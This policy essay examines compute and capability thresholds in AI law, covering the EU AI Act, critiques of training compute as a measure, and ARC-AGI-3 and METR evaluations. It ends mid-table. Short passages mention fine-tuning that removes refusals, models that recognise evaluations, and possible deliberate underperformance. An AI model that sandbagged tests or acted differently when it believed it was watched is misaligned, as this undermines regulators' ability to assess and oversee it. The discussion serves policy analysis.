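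The rule measures the size of a change better than its danger, because a short round of fine-tuning that uses a tiny fraction of the original compute can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The rule can also leave a model above 10^25 FLOP without a provider that has to report it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the second company as the provider, because the criterion is only indicative, but it would first have to find out about the model. If the second company was working on the first's behalf, the first would have to count the whole amount.

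### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order providers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time.

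The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. The office therefore already treats some models as systemic-risk models. The Commission does not appear to have published how many models providers have notified, whether anyone has contested the presumption, or whether it has designated any model below the threshold. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how the procedure is working.

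The Omnibus left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged, and the Commission seems not to have used its power to amend it. Under Article 51, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This is quicker than passing a new statute, which California would have to do to change its threshold. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

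In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, with support from two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to develop the means to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

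### Gaming and obsolescence under a rebuttable presumption

The presumption makes a badly placed threshold less harmful, but it corrects over-inclusion more reliably than under-inclusion. A provider above 10^25 FLOP has the evidence and a reason to contest an unjustified classification. Below that figure, the Commission usually has to discover the model and gather the evidence itself, and the duties begin only once it designates the model as equivalent under Annex XIII. A provider that expects to use slightly more than 10^25 FLOP therefore still has a good reason to stay below the threshold, although it cannot be sure that doing so will keep its model out of the class.

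Efficient and distilled models expose the same weakness. Article 51 already puts a model with high-impact capabilities in the class, whatever its compute, so its provider has the full duties as soon as the model has those capabilities. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further rules on tests, a provider has to notify it only about models that pass 10^25 FLOP or result from large modifications of models already in the class. A provider could match the best models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, privately conclude that its model fell slightly short, and not notify the Commission.

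For models above the threshold, the dispute is about evidence of capability rather than the amount of compute. Capability is closer to the law's purpose, but the provider chooses which results to submit, and the Act does not specify which tests identify the most advanced models. A provider could emphasise weak results or forecast low capability before training. The duty to notify again discourages this only if the Commission later notices the difference, which depends on its ability to test models itself. The AI Office is developing this ability and has sought experts' advice on evaluating systemic-risk models (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

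Because the standard moves as the best models improve, a provider whose model is well behind them can have it removed from the class without an amendment to the law. But if the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25 FLOP while computing gets cheaper, more providers will have to argue that their models are well behind, and a small staff will have to answer each one. Raising the threshold would be more efficient once most of these arguments succeed.

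The same standard can also stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack in 2026 will be just as useful to that attacker in 2029, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. The Commission could designate it for its wide reach, but not simply because its abilities remain harmful, since Annex XIII requires a model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the leading models.

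## Criticism of training compute as a measure, and the replies

California, New York and the EU all rely on training compute, and researchers have debated since 2024 whether it is the right measure. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that a law needs an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that compute is the best measure available.

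A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Training costs rise with compute, so a threshold spares small developers. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million. They also consider compute hard to manipulate. With a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, but a developer might be able to lower a model's test score without weakening the model.

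The link between compute and danger has three steps. First, researchers have trained many models of different sizes and found that more compute predictably lowers a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text), a pattern described by scaling laws. Second, models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Third, more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they fail. Heim and Koessler accept that each step is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

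### Smaller models that outperform larger ones

The main early critique, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that trains language models, and Cohere based its own advice to legislators, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on the essay. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question, but other researchers can check most of Hooker's evidence.

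Much of that evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public ranking of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributes such gains to better data and training methods.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because they count parameters. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Hooker also compared new models with old ones, whereas Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that the leading language models at any given time had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

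According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer use roughly a tenth of the compute in the earlier stage, pre-training, and get the same performance.

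Epoch AI also publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch labels its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 (121.5 to 134.0) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 (144.4 to 154.3) |
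| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 (146.4 to 157.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 (143.3 to 152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 (145.1 to 154.6) |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the training compute. This comparison exaggerates the general trend, since Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The comparison with GPT-4 is more awkward for the European Commission, because GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the two Chinese models are below it and score more than 20 points higher.

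Whether the threshold failed here depends on its purpose. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 already scored 153.7 on the index, so a law aimed at the most advanced models could reasonably leave Kimi out. A law written because GPT-4's abilities were worrying in themselves would have missed two models stronger than GPT-4. The index measures general ability, so a high score does not show that a model is dangerous.

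### How fast the compute requirement falls

The obsolescence objection rests on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much training compute a developer needs for a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. If a level of performance takes C₀ FLOP today, then after *t* months it takes:

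C = C₀ × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

If the compute needed to match a given model halves every 8 months, it falls tenfold in 8 × log₂10 months, or about 27. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later. The estimate's 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 17 to 47 months.

Most later estimates show a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, though it calls the method quite unreliable. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute. The median trend was a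 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average across levels was about 60-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which trained small models with older and newer methods, found slower progress. Its results imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year for models of around 10^23 FLOP.

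| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 34 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Some of the spread arises because the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI's includes post-training. The data are also poor, because companies often keep their compute secret and tests soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) reports that existing estimates still differ by an order of magnitude.

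The experimental study gives defenders some support, because it found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more compute over an older design as training runs grow. The saving was 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, developers that train small models get much less of the benefit, and the strongest models will still tend to come from the largest runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the study's estimates for real models rely on a long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were making their runs larger. A threshold with costly duties would give developers just below it a reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scale.

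Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually and helps everyone, so a developer with ten times the compute can use the same improvements and stay ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold will therefore continue to cover most of the newest and strongest models. The reply does not address dangerous abilities that first appear in the leading developers' models and remain dangerous when models trained with less compute acquire them.

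### Which way to move the threshold

Heim and Koessler show that more efficient training gives reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. Lowering it in step with efficiency would keep it at the same level of capability, but would also regulate more and more small developers.

They report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Over the 27 months in which better methods cut the compute requirement tenfold, cheaper chips would roughly halve the price of the remaining compute. A capability that cost $70 million to reach would then cost a little over $3 million. A regulator that kept lowering the threshold would soon be supervising university departments, but raising it to exempt them would mean accepting more risk.

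Gains in training efficiency set only an upper limit on how far the compute threshold needs to fall. If defences against cyberattacks improve, for example, a model of a given ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold can stay where it is or rise.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed top percentile of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler mention a similar idea, a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run. With Grok 4 as the largest run, that threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which covers GPT-5 but not GPT-4. Such rules would not need updating as training runs grow, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its rivals did. Like the EU's moving standard, they would also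 stop covering a model once it fell far enough behind newer ones, even if it was still dangerous.

Another proposal is to count effective compute, which multiplies a model's training FLOP by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a regulator measured Kimi K2.5 this way, taking as the reference GPT-4's release in March 2023, 34 months before Kimi K2.5 came out. If efficiency doubles every eight months on average, the model's effective compute is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it is about 4 × 10^27. The result can differ almost fortyfold depending on which study the regulator believes, which makes the measure useless as a legal threshold, and Heim and Koessler advise against it for now.

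### More computation when the model answers

Training compute leaves out inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to respond to requests. Users can get better results from a model by having it reason for longer, or by having it produce a hundred answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more inference compute. It also notes that the EU and American thresholds did not address inference.

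Hooker raised this objection before it mattered much in practice. OpenAI and its competitors have since released reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought such enhancements could be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute but were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower as a safety margin, but no legislature has said that it did so.

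*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model's performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to use most of it. Getting past such a plateau takes researchers a lot of work. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large groups of chips, which are easier for a government to monitor.

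Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix the threshold. The coding model in the earlier example has 300 billion parameters and used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in training. At two operations per parameter for each token, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens uses 6 × 10^14 FLOP. The model would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 92 billion such answers. A service that gave a billion answers a day would get there in three months, without the model becoming any more capable. Using a thousand times the usual computation on one dangerous request would add only 6 × 10^17 FLOP, a negligible part of the total.

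A law would therefore have to deal with inference separately, through rules on how people use the model. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring or restricting inference and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

### Distillation

Distilling a stronger model can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 0.02% of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1, though it excludes the ordinary training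 the student needs first.

The student loses some of its teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on a set of very hard science questions, while its students with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%. The smaller student still scored 83.9% on mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and can reduce it much more if the developer cares about only a few. This is a problem for a law concerned with one dangerous skill, since a small student might keep that skill while losing much of the rest.

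Some Chinese companies may already be distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the amount in the R1 example.

It is unclear how much of these companies' progress comes from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but does not close it. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* suggests that the practical performance of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, may be about what one would expect from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The low compute figures for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 do not show how much distillation contributed, because better data or methods could also explain them.

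Defenders can answer that a student model needs a teacher model, and the developer of a strong teacher is usually above the threshold. A law can require that developer to protect its model, and the developer can limit who uses it. This works only while the developer controls the teacher. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can generate training text from it. In the EU, the Commission can still designate the student based on its capabilities, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out, but the American state laws give regulators no such power.

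### Reused and combined models

Developers often build on models that others have released, and Hooker predicted that this would make it difficult to add up the compute behind the final product. Fine-tuning can change a model a great deal while barely changing the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the compute used for fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute, though Heim and Koessler found one large case of 14%.

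They would leave fine-tuning out of the count because it is small, often repeated and often done by other companies. They think the original developer should instead test the model with fine-tuning and similar enhancements applied, to find out what others could make it do. This division of labour is sensible if the original model is above the threshold, but nobody has a duty to do the testing if it is below.

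The advice to count only pre-training compute is outdated, and Europe and California were right to count post-training compute too. Until late 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, so Epoch AI expected the growth to slow.

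Mixture-of-experts models raise a different counting problem because they are divided into parts, only some of which process any one token. Hooker recommended that the law count the compute for every part, not only for those in use at a given moment. A rule that adds up every operation performed in training does this automatically.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to systems that combine separately trained models. Suppose a company joins ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, into a system that sends every task to several of them and compares the answers. Their combined training compute, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds California's threshold, but no single model reaches it. A law that counted the total would cover this company, but also any business that connects a few commercial models to handle its invoices. Hooker argues that risk depends on the whole system, including the tools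 a model can use. Heim and Koessler largely agree. They would regulate applications through separate laws, and say that most AI rules should not depend on compute.

Barnett also warns that developers may spread one training run over many small sites, making its compute harder for a government to see.

### Biology and other specialised models

A single compute threshold suits some fields much worse than others. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Data quality matters much more to their abilities, and researchers know little about how those abilities grow with compute.

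Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold. Hooker saw no sign that this model or others near the threshold were much more dangerous than earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low. Developers could also avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, which would leave them subject only to the general threshold of 10^26.

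Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds nearly agree about biological models. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for biology, and expect it to cover too many laboratories for a regulator to supervise. The order's revocation removed the American threshold for these models, and the 2026 pathogen policy leaves out most purely computational work.

A single threshold can also bring harmless models under regulation. Hooker notes that a language model needs more compute for each language it covers, so a developer that serves speakers of many languages may reach the threshold sooner than one that works only in English.

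### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main reply is that compute should only be used to decide which models get a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results would determine which safeguards the law required. The developer might have to take some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model from theft, but could drop them if the model turned out to be safe. The EU's presumption, which providers can contest, comes close to this design. EU law also uses size as a first filter for online platforms, which must assess their risks to society once they reach 45 million monthly users.

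This two-stage approach answers the objections about harmless models. A model trained inefficiently, or in forty languages, may exceed the compute threshold, but it then does badly on tests of dangerous skills. The approach also largely answers Hooker's complaint that two models with the same FLOP can differ greatly in safety, since the tests are meant to tell them apart.

Using a compute threshold to select models for testing cannot answer the objections about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A threshold selects 30 for testing, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and good tests clear the other 22. The remaining 2 dangerous models are among the 70 that the regulator does not test, so better tests would not find them. Efficient, distilled and specialised models can all fall below the threshold, as can models that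 become dangerous only with more inference or fine-tuning. Lowering the threshold to catch those 2 might mean testing another 50 models.

How much a threshold's mistakes matter depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duities such as registering a model with the government, arguing that registering a harmless model wastes little and that the government learns much more about what companies are building. The paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change before any law restricts how companies release their models. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

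Even light duties can become a burden when they apply to many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. No released model was known to have passed 10^26 when Hooker warned that a threshold set too high could become "decorative". It is now more likely that a regulator will receive more notifications than its staff can read.

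## Test scores as a legal line: AI evaluations in 2026

A law that defines regulated systems by their capabilities would reach the efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. But if a developer denied that its model had a capability, the regulator would have to prove that a particular version of the model, run in a particular way, performed the task well enough on the date when the duty applied. A civil court would usually have to find this more likely than not, and a criminal court would have to find it proven beyond reasonable doubt. The EU's standard of high-impact capabilities requires this kind of evidence, and so would the "precursor" traits in an American bill to ban superintelligence.

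ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI models learn unfamiliar games, shows how hard such proof can be. It does not measure danger, but its designers publish their methods in detail and tested many leading models in 2026.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the test in March 2026 and describes it in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by acting. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, which makes knowledge from training data less useful. The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

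The score depends on how many actions the model needs to finish each level, compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions taken by roughly the median person who completed the level, and *a* is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first.

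A model could score 75% overall by finishing every level with about 15% more actions than the human baseline, while a model that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels and always failed the last would score 67%.

What score counts as human performance is less clear. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A statute covering models that "match human performance" could be read as requiring either 100% or 48%.

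The technical report says a model that beats the human baseline can earn at most 115% for a level, but its full formula squares that limit, which allows up to 132%. A developer whose model scored just above a statutory threshold would have a reason to insist on the lower limit.

### One model on both sides of a 75% line

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A legislature that wanted to single out an exceptional model might have set its threshold at 75%, 150 times that score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but it scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup, which is below that threshold.

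The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what earlier information the model can use. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own memory features. For GPT-6 Astra, it kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can continue working from it.

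| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Above 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | Only when adapted |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Only when adapted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% | In both |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | Only when adapted |

Claude Fable 5.2's standard score is 79% according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and 81.2% according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup but appears to list each model's best score.

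A 75% threshold covers all four models in the adapted setup but only Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard one. The setup also determines which of the two November models appears more capable.

The line would have lasted less than six months in the adapted setup and less than eight in the standard one before a model passed it. A lower line of 10%, twenty times the best score in March, would have lasted four months, because Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

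### Which setup the law should use

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long games. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

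If a law is about what customers can do with a model, the settings that customers use are the better guide. The standard setup is more useful for comparing companies, because all their models get the same help. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder. That is enough for a public ranking, but a statute would also have to specify which result counts.

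A company's preferred test setup depends on what it has to gain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If a score above 75% had triggered legal duties, it would have had a reason to prefer the 62.7% score.

Other people can also raise a model's score after its release. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reported that the team's software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 95.35% without retraining the model. The software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The team combined runs at two effort levels and kept the better score for any game it repeated.

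A law could count the abilities a model gains from software that other people build around it, but that software could then bring the developer under the law after release, which the developer would have trouble predicting. Excluding this software would make the definition easier to apply but would omit abilities that users have.

High scores achieved with special software also need careful interpretation. The foundation hired researchers to build such software, called harnesses, using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Some of the gain on familiar games comes from the people who wrote the harness, so it may not show a general ability.

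The amount of reasoning a model does also affects its score. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its effort setting, and did better with no extra reasoning than with the "low" setting. The foundation had little time, so it tested Claude Opus 5 at only one of its effort levels. A definition that only requires a score above 75% lets the developer or tester choose among all these conditions.

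By December, a system running on a single workstation graphics card had scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system, which Frieder built from a freely available 176-billion-parameter model compressed to fit the card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices combined. The competition uses different hidden games, so this score is not directly comparable with those of the commercial models. But it suggests that a line meant for a few leading companies might soon also cover small teams.

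### Relying on a test that someone else runs

If a statute referred to "the official ARC-AGI-3 score", its meaning would depend on a private organisation, as California's car rules depend on SAE International. The technical report said that official scores would not use a harness, but by September the foundation had decided to publish results both with and without one.

A developer trying to avoid the definition could challenge ARC Prize's testing procedures. The foundation's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but the published GPT-6 Astra runs cost roughly $17,000 to $50,000. Under the same policy, the foundation uses a single run instead of averaging several. These choices are reasonable for a small nonprofit with limited money, but in court, a developer whose system scored slightly above the line would argue that a second run might have scored below it.

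Developers cannot check exactly where they stand relative to the line, because they don't have the hidden games, and the public games are an uncertain guide. According to the technical report, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but according to the current policy, they are harder than the semi-private set. When the foundation verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the two sets. A developer that scored 70% on the public games could not be sure it was below a 75% line.

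A tester may also be unable to test a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed the private questions. The terms had this effect whether or not Anthropic intended to avoid the test. If a law depended on an official score, a company could stay outside the definition by offering access only on terms the tester could not accept.

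Safeguards also make test scores harder to interpret. In Agents' Last Exam, a separate test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It treated some science questions as dangerous and passed them to an older model. The result may accurately describe the product customers buy, but it does not show what the model could do if someone disabled or got around the safeguards. A regulator that cares about the underlying ability needs access to a version without the safeguards.

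### A model's best and usual performance

The word "capable" can mean that a model succeeds once, usually or almost every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, shows how much the choice of meaning matters. It collects 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when the test required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

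Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor. A law on medical advice should care about the floor, since a patient may get only one answer. A law against computer break-ins should care more about the ceiling, because an attacker can try again after each failure. If a model finds a working attack in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is:

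1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A test reporting an average success rate of 10% could make this model look weak. The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and can easily try again after a failure. Both are often true for someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer, but much less so for someone growing a dangerous pathogen. The number of attempts used in a legal test should therefore depend on the harm the law is meant to prevent.

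### Longer tasks and harder measurement

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to measure ability in a unit that stays meaningful as models improve. It uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

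A legislature could set a line in hours, which would be easier to understand than a game score and would have no maximum, unlike a percentage. But if the trend continued, models would reach a line set at eight times the present level in only about 11 months. To test whether a model had crossed it, evaluators would need tasks that take a skilled person 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. They would also have to pay people to do enough of these tasks to establish how long the tasks take.

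Tasks of that length are also harder to mark. Two experts may disagree about whether a month of research was good, whereas a program either passes its checks or fails them. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Human performance becomes a less useful scale once models exceed it. A regulator could restrict the definition to tasks with clear answers, but would then miss important abilities that are difficult to score.

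Legislators would also have to decide whether 50% is the right success rate. A model that completes half of its day-long tasks may fail too often to work alone, but an attacker may need it to succeed far less often.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One properly checked success shows that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also result from the harness, the effort setting, a refusal or bad luck. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggested that it was poor at them, but other software later raised its score above 95%.

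More attempts reduce the role of luck but do not remove it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 3% of the time. The chance of no successes in 100 independent attempts is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A tester could therefore report 100 failures, yet someone who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the test represents the real task, which is often harder to establish than the success rate on the test.

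Low scores are even weaker evidence because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks how a model behaves, for example whether it follows its instructions honestly. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from how it would with customers.

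The institute's result does not show that the model hid any skill, because the institute tested behaviour rather than ability, and a model can recognise signs of a test and still do its best. But when a model may have recognised a test, a regulator must also rule out deliberate underperformance as the explanation for a low score. This possibility casts much less doubt on a high score, because a model cannot solve problems beyond its ability by trying harder.

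Because of this difference, it matters who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model has an ability, a developer benefits from weak testing and uncertain results. If the developer must prove that its model lacks the ability, few developers of advanced models could satisfy a strict court. It may be fair to require that proof before releasing a developer from reporting duties, but requiring it to avoid a ban or prison would treat developers as guilty because the evidence is uncertain.

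### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have faced this problem in their own safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that should lead to stronger precautions. The 2025 versions used similar tests for biological and chemical weapons but left the final decision to people within each company.

| Company and framework | Example of a capability threshold | Who decides |
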